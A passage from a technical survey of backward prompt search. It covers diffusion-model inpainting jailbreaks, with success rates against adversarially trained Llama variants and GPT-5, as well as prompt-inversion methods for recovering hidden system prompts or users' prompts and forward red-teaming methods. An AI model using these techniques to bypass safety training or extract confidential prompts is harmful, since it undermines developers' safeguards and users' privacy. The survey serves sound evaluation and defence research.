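- Given the target output y, the surrogate's distribution over prompts is within ε₁ of the reference's.
- Given any prompt, the target's distribution over replies is within ε₂ of the reference's.

The argument then has three steps:

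1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so moving a distribution by at most ε₂ changes the average score by at most ε₂. Therefore r_f(x) ≥ r_q(x) − ε₂.
2. Let S be the set of prompts with r_q(x) ≥ τ + ε₂. By the first step, every prompt in S has r_f(x) ≥ τ, so it succeeds on the target.
3. The reference gives S a probability of q(S), given the output y. The surrogate is within ε₁ of the reference, so it gives S a probability of at least q(S) − ε₁.

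If a is the chance that one sampled prompt succeeds, then a ≥ q(S) − ε₁. For N independent samples,

P(at least one success) ≥ 1 − (1 − (q(S) − ε₁))^N.

Suppose that, under the reference, 5% of the prompts that lead to the output belong to S, so q(S) = 0.05. The table shows what the bound guarantees for surrogates of different quality.

| ε₁ | Success per sample | At least one success in 100 samples |
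|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 0.05 | at least 0.99 |
| 0.03 | at least 0.02 | at least 0.87 |
| 0.045 | at least 0.005 | at least 0.39 |
| 0.05 or more | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Once ε₁ reaches q(S), the surrogate could give every prompt in S a probability of zero and still satisfy the assumption.

A surrogate can also do very well without any guarantee. If it gave S a probability of 0.5, ε₁ would have to be at least 0.45 and the bound would be useless, but half of the surrogate's prompts would work. In follow-up work, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues improved the surrogate with preference optimisation (*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, 2026).

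An ε₁ of 0.03 is very demanding, although Lüdke and colleagues call their assumptions mild. They mention Pinsker's inequality, by which the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.03 this way requires a divergence of no more than 0.0018 nats over the whole prompt, or 0.00006 nats per token for a 30-token prompt. Papadopoulos and colleagues found a gap of 0.022 nats per token between their forward and reverse models in English, more than 300 times as much. The true distance can be smaller than Pinsker's limit, but nobody can check whether it is, because q is unknown.

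The experiments also depart from the theorem's assumption that prompts are random draws from the surrogate's distribution. The sampler mostly keeps the token predictions with the highest probability, and ε₁ would have to account for this difference too.

### Safety-trained targets

The second assumption is harder to defend, because safety training is meant to move a model away from the text it learned from. Suppose the replies to a harmful request score 0.9 on average under the reference, while the target nearly always refuses and its replies average 0.05. Then ε₂ must be at least 0.85. With a threshold of 0.5, S contains only prompts that score at least 1.35. No score can exceed 1, so S is empty and the theorem gives no guarantee.

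Lüdke and colleagues reply that the formula 1 − (1 − a)^N holds without either assumption. Safety training reduces the number of prompts that work, but the search depends on the probability that the surrogate gives to those that remain. A tester can measure this probability by counting how many sampled prompts succeed. In their experiments, models with extra training against attacks took more samples to break, but still produced most of the tested behaviours.

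This answers the objection to the method, but it replaces the guarantee with a measurement. The tester can learn the overlap only by running prompts on the target, and the result for one target may not hold for another. A failed search also doesn't show that the overlap is zero. Lüdke and colleagues sampled 2,000 prompts per behaviour. If none of them works, the chance of success per prompt could still be as high as 0.15% (at 95% confidence).

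They also suggest that the reference could be the safety-trained target itself, which makes ε₂ zero. ε₁ then accounts for the whole mismatch. For example, a surrogate trained on web text would rarely generate the prompts that trigger the museum chatbot's Tuesday fault. Like a reverse model trained on web pages, it is suited to finding failures that follow from training text it shares with the target.

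The theory does correctly predict that training the target on prompts from a diffusion model, as Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) did in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, reduces inpainting's success, and the reduction is substantial.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Lüdke and colleagues say that inpainting works with base models, which have only learned to fill in general text, but works poorly with instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to answer requests. They give no success rates for the instruction-tuned models.

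The likely reason is how developers tune these models. LLaDA's instruction tuning masked only tokens in the reply and always left the prompt visible. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, examined the effect on harmless tasks. In one test, they gave published instruction-tuned models solved school mathematics problems and had them fill in a blank with text to put before new problems. Dream's accuracy was 79.3% when it saw 16 solved examples and 54.3% with the text it had filled in. In one example printed in the paper, LLaDA filled the blank with only end-of-text markers.

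Fujinuma and Sakaguchi then fine-tuned LLaDA with masks in both the prompt and the reply. They tested it by having it fill in gaps in the instructions for a judge model, such as the descriptions of each score. They then measured the correlation between the resulting judge's scores and human ratings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

| LLaDA version | Correlation with human ratings |
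|---|---|
| Published instruction-tuned model | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned with masks in replies only | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuned with masks in prompts and replies | 0.55 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on examples of judging, even when the prompts were fully visible, though masking the prompts also helped. Some of the prompts that worked were ones a person wouldn't write. On a similar task, LLaDA replaced descriptions such as "very poor" with numbers such as 1.2, which made the judge more likely to give decimal scores and brought its scores closer to the human ratings.

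Lüdke and colleagues propose that developers could limit misuse by releasing only instruction-tuned diffusion models. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi started from such models and, with a modest change to fine-tuning, restored their ability to fill in prompts. If the same holds for harmful outputs, which they did not test, withholding the base model would hinder only people who can't fine-tune the released one.

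### Pretraining scale

The theory predicts that a surrogate closer to the reference will find more working prompts. Lüdke and colleagues tested this with three base models trained on different amounts of text. The table shows attack success rates on 100 harmful behaviours against three versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different kind of extra training against attacks: latent adversarial training (LAT), Circuit Breakers and MixAT.

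| Surrogate | Training tokens | LAT | Circuit Breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 0.58 trillion | 3% | 39% | 5% |
| LLaDA | 2.3 trillion | 96% | 98% | 80% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 20 trillion | 98% | 100% | 88% |

Success rises with the amount of training text in every column, which Lüdke and colleagues regard as direct support for the prediction. But nearly all of the increase comes between Dream and LLaDA, which also differ in how they were trained. Dream's developers converted it to diffusion from a forward model, so the 0.58 trillion tokens leave out the text that the original model was trained on. Zhu and colleagues report that Dream scored 69.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.9 for LLaDA and 64.6 for LLaDA-MoE, so it was hardly short of general knowledge.

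Lüdke and colleagues acknowledge that Dream's origin probably made it worse at sampling prompts from replies. If so, training for diffusion from the start may matter more than the number of training tokens. Comparing LLaDA with LLaDA-MoE is a fairer test of scale, although their architectures differ. LLaDA-MoE, which was trained on almost nine times as much text, succeeded on two more behaviours for each of the first two targets and eight more for the third, where there was more room for improvement.

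Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled diffusion language models up to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*, and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps LLaDA's training objective. DiffusionGemma (Thakoor, 2026, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*) was converted from a forward model, as Dream was. It has 25.2 billion parameters and refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel, at roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single processor. If conversion was Dream's problem, DiffusionGemma may be a worse surrogate than its size suggests.

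Masking may also lose its dominance. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) describes a revival of models that use continuous noise instead of masking. Few researchers have used diffusion models of any type to find prompts. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found only four published papers that use them to generate attacks on text models.

### Fluency of the prompts

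Lüdke and colleagues found that the inpainted prompts had similar perplexity under the target model to prompts from UltraChat, questions that people wrote for a public dataset, and the plain harmful requests of the test set. Inpainting avoids the pseudoprompts that searches based only on likelihood tend to produce, because the surrogate generates text like its training data, which is mostly fluent. A filter that blocks prompts with high perplexity would therefore stop few inpainted prompts unless it also blocked many ordinary ones.

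The generated prompts have low perplexity, but that does not make them typical of what users type. One of the three prompts printed in the paper starts in the middle of a sentence, and another is a series of questions and answers that begins with an answer. Both look like pieces of a web page.

Lüdke and colleagues also took the surrogate's guess at the full prompt after each diffusion step and ran it on a Llama model. The judge's average score for the replies rose steadily over the steps. They conclude that the diffusion process itself moves towards more effective prompts. But the published curve includes only prompts that eventually succeeded, so it had to finish high. A curve that included the failures would be better evidence that the process improves prompts in general.

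### Guidance from the target model

Ordinary inpainting doesn't use the target model until the prompts are finished. Lüdke and colleagues also tried a guided version, in which the surrogate generates several candidate prompts at each step. Each candidate x is scored by P_f(y|x), the probability that the target model gives to the desired output y after that prompt. The search continues from the candidate with the highest score.

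In theory, this should help. If the surrogate samples prompts from P(x|y), weighting them by the target's likelihood gives

P(x|y) × P_f(y|x).

In the museum example, this weighting would raise prompt B, the request to finish the old joke, from one third of the samples to more than 99.9%.

In practice, guidance was no better than using the same computation to try more unguided prompts. A search that scores five candidates at each of 20 steps calls the target 100 times to produce one prompt. In the worked case with a success rate of 2% per sample, 100 unguided prompts have an 87% chance of including at least one that works. If scoring a candidate takes about as much computation as testing a finished prompt, the single guided prompt would need at least an 87% chance of working to match them.

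Lüdke and colleagues note that unguided inpainting already succeeded on most behaviours, which left little for guidance to improve. Guidance might be more useful for faults peculiar to one target, since the scores are the search's only information about the target. But guidance can only select among the candidates that the surrogate proposes, so it can't find the museum chatbot's fault if none of them mentions Tuesday.

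## Recovering the prompt that was actually used

The searches described so far succeed if they find any prompt that produces the target output. Prompt inversion is harder because it must find the prompt that somebody actually used. An attacker might recover that prompt to copy a company's hidden instructions, and a developer might recover it to learn what led to a harmful reply.

### Why one output is rarely enough

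Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, give the example of a model that answers "2". The prompt may have been "1+1" or "3-1", and the answer doesn't show which. The best anyone can do is name the most probable prompt. For the museum chatbot's green-cheese reply, that is prompt A, the ordinary question about the moon. This guess would be right at most two times in three, however much computation was used.

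Further replies to the same prompt would help. If a model independently gives replies y₁ to yₙ to one unknown prompt, then

P(x|y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ P(x) × P(y₁|x) × … × P(yₙ|x).

Suppose a visitor sends the same prompt twice and gets the cheese sentence both times. The posterior of prompt B, the request to finish the old joke, rises from one third to more than 99.9%, because prompt A would almost never produce the sentence twice. If the second reply is instead about something else, the posterior of A rises to 80%.

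The model's probabilities narrow down the possible prompts faster. The cheese sentence has a different probability after each of the museum's three prompts, so anyone who could see that probability would know the prompt immediately.

### Inverting one list of probabilities

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) recovers prompts from the probabilities a model assigns to every possible first token of its reply, of which Meta's Llama 2 has 32,000. To see how much these probabilities reveal, the researchers replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym. This altered the exact digits of the probabilities much later in the text, even where the likely next tokens had hardly changed. Much of the information was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

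The inverter is a network with 222 million parameters that takes the list of probabilities as input and generates a prompt. It was trained on a collection of 2.33 million instructions. On new instructions from the same collection, it recovered 26.6% of the prompts exactly for Llama 2 7B and 23.4% for the chat version. A similar network given one sampled reply instead of the probabilities recovered none exactly.

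Many of the failures were close. One prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The inverter recovered the form of the question but got every name and date wrong, producing a question about whether *The Catcher in the Rye* won the Pulitzer Prize in the year it came out.

The inverter also depends on the model it was trained for. Its token F1, which measures shared tokens on a scale from 0 to 100, was 77.7 on Llama 2 7B but 54.9 on the 13-billion-parameter version. It cannot use lists from a model with a different vocabulary.

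Few commercial services show the full list of token probabilities. But some let users raise the score of a chosen token, and users can work out its probability from the increase needed to make the model select it. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary can take hundreds of thousands of queries.

### Probabilities over several steps

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found that most of the list is redundant. A model computes all its token probabilities from a hidden state h, a list of D numbers, where D is usually a few thousand. The probability of token i is

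pᵢ = exp(wᵢ·h) / Z,

where wᵢ is a fixed list of D weights for that token and Z is the same for every token. Dividing one probability by another removes Z, so

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h.

Each difference is a linear equation in the D unknown numbers of h. The probabilities of D + 1 suitable tokens give D independent equations, so someone who knows the weights can solve for h. Someone who doesn't know them still gets the same linear transformation of h each time, which an inverter can learn to use. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 4,600 probabilities would be enough, instead of all 100,277.

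The saving makes it practical for Nazir and colleagues' method, PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), to record the probabilities at many steps of the reply. Later steps help because models tend to repeat or paraphrase the request. In one example, the inverter could recover the word "afraid" from the prompt only once the model had written "fear".

The table shows the share of prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat. One of the methods, output2prompt, uses 64 replies to the same prompt and no probabilities (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024, *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*).

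| Method | Instructions similar to the training data | Programming requests | Requests from a safety dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 1 step | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| output2prompt, 64 replies | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| PILS, 16 steps | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| PILS, same inverter, 32 steps | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| PILS, trained on 32 steps, 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

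The paper's main result, a rise in recovery rate from 17% to 60%, comes from the programming requests, where the best earlier method used text alone. Most of that rise came from observing more of the reply, since the same inverter went from 23.4% to 56.7% when it was given 32 steps instead of 16. On the safety dataset, PILS still failed to recover seven in eight prompts.

Llama 3 Instruct, a newer target, was harder to invert. PILS recovered 32.6% of its ordinary instructions, 21.6% of its programming requests and 5.1% of the safety requests. Nazir and colleagues suspect that the model's more thorough safety and instruction training is the reason. PILS also transferred poorly to other model families. When they tested an inverter trained on Llama 2 against Mistral 7B, its token F1 was 37.7, compared with 61.0 for output2prompt. They suggest that the inverter had learned peculiarities of Llama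 2's probabilities, whereas text differs little between models.

### Recovery from replies alone

Output2prompt needs about 30,000 training prompts, far fewer than the inverter of Morris and colleagues. It recovered 21.1% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat and 41.0% from the version without chat training, which is more likely to repeat its prompt. Using 64 replies probably explains much of the improvement over the single-reply inverter that recovered nothing, but going from 64 to 256 barely changed the results.

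A recovered prompt can be useful without matching the original exactly. Output2prompt reconstructed "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?" as "What is the name of the Japanese god of the sea in Shinto?" This isn't an exact recovery, but it would be good enough for anyone who only wanted a prompt that produces the same answer.

Exact recovery fell to 9.0% on replies from GPT-3.5 and to 6.1% on replies from Google's Gemma 2B. It was close to zero on two other collections of prompts, even with Llama 2 Chat as the target.

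Replies also can't be used to recover instructions that did not affect them. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov describe a hidden prompt that instructs a model to act as a historian until the user types a certain keyword, and then as a futurist. Someone who doesn't know the keyword will recover only the historian instruction. Similarly, if the museum's hidden instructions contained a faulty line about Tuesdays, nobody could find it from replies to questions about other days.

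*Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) infers prompts without training a model. It shows GPT-3.5 a few replies to a prompt and asks what the prompt was. Given a single reply about start-up ideas, GPT-3.5 guessed a prompt that included two details from the reply, customer service and cybersecurity. Given five replies, it left these details out, presumably because a detail that appears in only one reply is unlikely to come from the prompt. The full method writes five candidate prompts, runs them on the target model and revises them over several rounds so that their replies overlap more with the originals. This takes 230 queries per prompt.

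Ye and colleagues also work from text, but they need the target model's weights. They train a small network to convert a reply into internal numbers that the target model can use to write out the prompt. With one reply per prompt and 15,000 training prompts from each of eight datasets, they recovered 10.4% of user prompts exactly, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt under the same conditions. For developers' instructions, which are longer, they used eight replies per prompt and recovered 0.4% exactly, or two out of 500. When they attached the trained network to other models without retraining, exact recovery of user prompts was 6.8% for Llama 2 13B, 1.7% for Llama 3 8B and 0.9% for Qwen2 7B.

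### Similarity scores

Because exact recovery is rare, many papers emphasise cosine similarity. An embedding model turns the recovered prompt and the original into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Papers usually multiply it by 100. Output2prompt scored 96.7 on its main test, and Li and Klabjan, who report no exact matches, scored 90.1 on a mixed set of 100 prompts.

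These scores are less impressive than they look. Li and Klabjan's score fell from 90.1 to 71.2 for the same prompts with a newer embedding model. In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024) used the older embedding model and found that random text scored 70 against the original prompts. The single-reply inverter scored 90.2 even though it never recovered a prompt exactly.

The term "exact match" can also be misleading. *PTP*, which trains a reverse model on text generated by the target, reports an exact-match score of 64.8 and an average token F1 of 63.6 from a single reply. An identical prompt has a token F1 of 100, so at most 63.6% of the recovered prompts can be identical, and the exact-match score must measure something looser.

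A method can be good at finding prompts that produce replies similar to the original but poor at finding the prompt that was actually used. In the same paper, the prompts from Li and Klabjan's method shared little wording with the originals, scoring 11.9 for common word sequences against 67.0 for PTP's prompts. But the target model's replies to them were about as close in meaning to the original replies as its replies to PTP's prompts were, scoring 88.8 against 88.1.

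### Hidden states are almost surely unique

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a model's hidden states do identify the prompt. In a standard language model, the hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities of the next token. The theorem says that two different prompts almost surely lead to different final hidden states, where "almost surely" means with probability one over the random choice of the model's starting weights. The proof goes roughly as follows:

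1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. The distance is zero when the prompts collide.
2. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.
3. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights by hand that keep the two prompts apart.
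4. Random starting weights therefore have no chance of landing exactly on a collision. Training by gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any, so it creates no collisions either.
5. The number of prompts up to the maximum length is finite, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model they tested. They counted a pair as a collision if the distance between its hidden states was below 0.000001, and the smallest distance in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no collisions in Llama 3 or Qwen models, even after rounding the internal numbers to 8 bits.

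But the theorem assumes exact real numbers, and computers round. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes up to 15.6 bits, so some prompts longer than about 4,200 tokens must share a final hidden state. Most of those prompts would be gibberish. The theorem is a good guide for prompts of ordinary length.

Nikolaou and colleagues recover prompts with an algorithm called SipIt. It tries tokens in the first position until the resulting hidden state matches the recorded one, keeps that token and moves on to the second position. It recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. SipIt needs the hidden state at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the hidden state at the last position alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski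 and Majewski, 2026) used a different search on GPT-2's last layer and recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly.

None of this makes text outputs invertible. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to the full list of next-token probabilities. So, apart from rounding, the information is lost only when the model picks a token and discards the rest of the list. Suppose "cheese" has a probability of 0.500 after one prompt and 0.501 after another. An observer who sees only whether the model says "cheese" would need about 4 million replies to tell the prompts apart with 98% confidence. If the model always picks its most probable token, and that is "cheese" for both prompts, no number of replies would be enough.

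### Investigating a reported output

Developers sometimes learn of a harmful reply from a public complaint that leaves out the prompt. Skapars and colleagues imagine a developer who hears that its quiz model insulted a family during a game. The user may have found a real fault or invented the insult. Skapars and colleagues argue that the developer can defend the model only by reconstructing the prompt that produced the insult or proving that no such prompt exists.

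They distinguish exact inversion, which recovers the original prompt x, from weak inversion, which finds any prompt x′ with

P(y|x′) ≥ P(y|x).

The main search uses a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of prompts and keeps those that make the reported output most probable. The table shows results for 30 short prompts from public chatbot conversations, after 200 minutes of searching.

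| Starting prompts | Weak inversion before search | Weak inversion after search | Exact inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 13% | 31% | 0% |
| Samples from a trained inverter | 72% | 83% | 0% |
| Copies of the output | 86% | 99% | 0% |

In a longer test with 50 prompts, the search had still not recovered any prompt exactly after 2,400 minutes. When it started from the inverter's guesses, it made them less similar to the original prompts, because it moved towards any text that made the output more likely.

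A failed search is only weak evidence that a complaint is false. Every test case had at least one qualifying prompt, the original, but the search from random text failed to find one in 69% of cases. Suppose a developer thinks that half of all complaints are invented and that the search never succeeds on an invented output. A failed search would then raise the probability that a complaint is invented from 50% to only 59%.

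The 99% success rate is no better as evidence. The successful prompts mostly contained the output, with extra text that seemed to make the model repeat it. Such a prompt can work even for a sentence the model had never produced before, so finding one doesn't show that the user told the truth. Even when the prompt doesn't contain the output, it may be a pseudoprompt. One pseudoprompt gave GPT-2 a 39% chance of producing a mild insult, while a direct request for an insult gave it almost no chance.

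For most models, it is hopeless to try to prove that no prompt could produce a given output. If a model samples from its whole vocabulary, every output has some tiny probability after every prompt. The developer would have to set a threshold, such as one in a million, and show that no possible prompt makes the output more likely than that. It is more practical to look for a natural prompt that regularly elicits the output without containing it. If the developer finds one, they should fix the model's response to it, whether or not the user typed that prompt.

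### The privacy cost

A developer who keeps logs can usually look up the prompt behind a complaint, so inversion is more useful to people without access to the logs, including auditors, competitors and thieves. Morris and colleagues note that hidden prompts make language models harder to scrutinise and regulate. That is a reason to recover developers' instructions, but a much weaker reason to recover what private users typed.

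Even an inexact reconstruction of a prompt can invade someone's privacy. If a person asks about an illness and publishes the reply, recovering just the topic reveals the sensitive part. An inverter may also supply the wrong name, as it did with Steinbeck, and implicate someone else, so investigators should treat a recovered prompt as a lead to check against other evidence. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov advise users never to put confidential information in prompts whose outputs will be public, and advise companies not to rely on secret prompts to protect their products from copying.

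Hidden states are a greater risk because they allow exact recovery. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) points out that any system that caches, logs or transmits them is effectively handling a complete copy of the user's text. Some services split a model across computers owned by different people, and the computers pass hidden states to one another. If a company deletes its users' prompts but keeps the hidden states, the prompts can still be recovered. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored hidden states should fall under the same data-protection rules as prompts.

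The available defences all have drawbacks. Services can stop users from adjusting token scores, which blocks PILS but removes a feature that some customers use. Returning only text and always choosing the most probable token, which Morris and colleagues call foolproof, limits an attacker to one reply per prompt. But when the secret is a developer's instructions, the attacker can still collect different replies by asking different questions. Ye and colleagues added noise inside the model, which hindered their own method more than random sampling did. At the most balanced setting they found, the noise also lowered the quality score of the model's normal replies by about 8%.

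## Coverage and cost compared with forward search

For a developer testing a model before release, any prompt that produces a failure is useful, because there is no original prompt to recover. A search method should therefore be judged by how many failures it finds and how much computation it takes. Forward search, which proposes prompts and runs the target model on them, had found many failures before anyone tried backward models.

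### Forward search in 2022 and 2023

Perez and colleagues found 18,444 offensive replies in their chatbot test, then used the questions that drew them to generate harder ones. In one method, they showed the question-writing model five earlier questions as examples. They picked each example with a probability proportional to e^(10r), where r is the classifier's estimate of how likely the reply was to be offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1. The new questions drew offensive replies more often and were about as varied as the old ones. Fine-tuning on the questions that had drawn offensive replies worked about equally well but reduced the variety, and reinforcement learning drew offensive replies most often.

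One of the reinforcement-learning models wrote questions as difficult and varied as those that paid human testers had written to provoke chatbots. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the half million that the language model wrote without special training, so the latter show more about what happens to polite users.

Random generation is a slow way to find rare failures. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, adjusted the prompt and the output together, using an algorithm called ARCA. The tester writes a score φ(x, y) that is high for the wanted combination, such as a French prompt with an English reply. ARCA then looks for the prompt x and output y that maximise

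φ(x, y) + λ log P(y|x),

where λ sets the weight of the second term, which favours outputs that the target would actually give. At each step, ARCA uses gradients to shortlist replacements for one token of the prompt or output, computes the exact score of each and keeps the best. It stops when the score is high enough and y is the reply that the target gives by always choosing its most probable token. This is certain to be the case if P(y|x) is above 0.5, because every token of y must then have a probability above 0.5.

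This approach does not require the tester to know the exact output in advance. ARCA reliably found harmless-looking prompts that made GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early models without safety training, give toxic replies. AutoPrompt, an older gradient method, found none.

ARCA can also search for a prompt that produces a fixed output. In tests on GPT-2, it succeeded 72% of the time when the output was a given US senator's name, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt. Some of the prompts it found exposed factual errors, such as GPT-2 completing "Oklahoma Senator" with the name of John Cornyn, who represents Texas. When the output was a three-token toxic comment, both methods failed more than half the time, although some of those comments may have been impossible to elicit.

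Many of ARCA's prompts were gibberish, so the researchers added a fluency term and held the opening words fixed. They also had to replace the neural network that scored toxicity with a simpler word-by-word score, because ARCA found non-toxic text that the network scored as toxic.

### Inpainting against five forward methods

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* has the most extensive comparison of backward and forward search. Lüdke and colleagues tested inpainting, in which a diffusion model fills in the prompt before a fixed output, on 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. They compared it with GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and two other forward methods, PGD and AutoDAN. PGD adjusts a prompt as a set of continuous numbers and converts it to tokens, while AutoDAN evolves prompts that people wrote. The last three targets in the table are versions of Llama 3 with extra training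 against attacks.

| Target | Inpainting | Best-of-N | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 97% | 33% | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 57% | 97% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 70% | 25% | 59% | 13% |
| LAT | 98% | 6% | 20% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| Circuit Breakers | 100% | 77% | 8% | 7% | 1% | 3% |
| MixAT | 88% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

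On the three ordinary models, inpainting did no better than Best-of-N, which only makes random changes to the request. Inpainting's advantage was on the specially trained models, especially LAT and MixAT, where every forward method failed on at least 80% of the behaviours.

The methods had different numbers of attempts. Inpainting and Best-of-N each had 2,000 per behaviour, while PAIR had 20. GCG, AutoDAN and PGD ran for at most 500, 100 and 1,000 steps, respectively. If every attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, a method would succeed at least once 2% of the time with 20 attempts and 86% of the time with 2,000. The table therefore can't show whether a single inpainted prompt is better than a single PAIR prompt.

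The comparison with Best-of-N is fairer in this respect. Lüdke and colleagues also had two ordinary language models write 2,000 paraphrases of each harmful request. Paraphrases from the better of the two, a model without safety training, succeeded on 59% of the behaviours against LAT, 41% against Circuit Breakers and 20% against MixAT. Writing many fluent versions of a request therefore explains part of inpainting's success, but inpainting still succeeds much more often.

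Part of this gap could come from the judging. A paraphrase keeps the original request, but an inpainted prompt may ask for something else. Lüdke and colleagues define the judge's score as a function of the reply and the prompt, but don't specify whether that prompt is the original request or the inpainted one.

Suppose the behaviour is telling museum visitors that the moon is made of green cheese, and the inpainted prompt asks for a children's story about a cheese moon, which the target writes. The story fails if it is judged against the original behaviour, because it doesn't present the claim as fact. A judge that read only the inpainted prompt might count it as a success, because the target did what the prompt asked. Most of the forward methods keep the original request in the prompt, so the choice of what to judge against would affect them less.

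Success rates also depended on the judge model. With the HarmBench judge, inpainting's success rate fell from 98% to 82% for LAT, from 100% to 91% for Circuit Breakers and from 88% to 45% for MixAT. Under the same judge, Best-of-N scored 3%, 85% and 1%, respectively. Inpainting still came first on all three models, but its lead on Circuit Breakers was only six points.

### Compute, transfer and diversity

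Lüdke and colleagues used model size and the number of tokens to estimate how many arithmetic operations each method needs. They report that inpainting was orders of magnitude more efficient than the competing methods. However, they left out the computation needed to run the target model on the finished prompts, which is nearly all the computation in Best-of-N.

A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token. By that estimate, generating one inpainted prompt takes very roughly 15 trillion operations, and having an 8-billion-parameter target write a 256-token reply takes about 5 trillion. An inpainting attempt involves both steps, so it uses about four times as much compute as a Best-of-N attempt. Best-of-N could therefore use less compute overall on the ordinary models, depending on how many attempts each method needs. Counting the compute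 for generating prompts matters much less in the comparison with GCG, which runs the target on hundreds of candidates at every step.

The omitted cost may matter more to someone who pays for each reply. Testing 2,000 prompts for each of 100 behaviours takes 200,000 replies from every target.

A separate test on OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave each method 100 attempts per behaviour. Inpainting succeeded on 53% of the behaviours, Best-of-N on 13%, GCG on 4% and PGD on 1%. This shows that inpainted prompts transfer well to a commercial model, at least with its reasoning set to the minimum. The test is less complete for forward search, because GCG and PGD had optimised their prompts against Llama 3, and because it left out PAIR, which can adapt its prompts to a commercial model's replies.

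Transfer among the open models was similarly uneven. GCG's success rate on Phi 4 Mini was 97% with prompts optimised against that model and 29% with prompts optimised against Llama 3. PAIR's prompts for Llama 3 worked slightly better on Phi 4 Mini than the prompts it wrote for Phi 4 Mini itself (41% against 33%). PAIR's prompts probably transfer more easily because they are readable, like the prefixes from Pfau and colleagues' reverse model.

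Inpainting also produced the most diverse prompts, as measured by comparing the meanings of pairs of prompts. GCG and Best-of-N repeat the same request in every attempt, so their prompts are bound to be similar. A method can produce diverse prompts and still have poor coverage, because irrelevant prompts also raise the diversity score. A list of questions about sandwiches, planets and opening hours would be very diverse, even if none of them made the museum's chatbot mention green cheese.

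### When training pays for itself

Inpainting uses a diffusion model that someone else has already trained. Training a prompt generator, such as the investigator models of Li and colleagues, is worthwhile only if the tester runs many searches.

Suppose that training takes 10⁷ model calls, after which each backward search takes 10³, while a forward search takes 10⁵. For n target outputs, backward search is cheaper when

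10⁷ + 10³n < 10⁵n.

Backward search therefore takes fewer calls than forward search only when n is greater than 10⁷ / 99,000, or about 101.01. With 101 outputs, backward search takes 10,101,000 calls and forward search takes 10,100,000. With 102 outputs, backward search takes 10,102,000 calls and forward search takes 10,200,000.

The result depends heavily on how often backward search succeeds. If it fails for half of the outputs and the tester has to run a forward search for each of those, the average saving per output falls from 99,000 calls to 49,000. Backward search would then produce a net saving only from the 205th output.

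The comparison also depends on how long the generator remains useful. If the developer updates the target model after every 50 outputs and has to retrain the generator each time, backward search takes about 10 million calls per version, while forward search takes only 5 million. A generator that transfers between versions avoids this retraining but may miss new faults.

### Measuring coverage and realism

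An attack success rate counts a behaviour as found after one successful prompt, however many others exist. To measure how well a sampler reproduces the whole posterior, Xun and colleagues use two forms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let P be the true posterior and q the distribution of the sampler's successful samples. The forward KL divergence is

KL(P‖q) = E_P[log(P/q)],

where the average is over samples from the true posterior. It is high when the sampler rarely or never produces examples that are common in the posterior, so it measures coverage. The reverse KL divergence is

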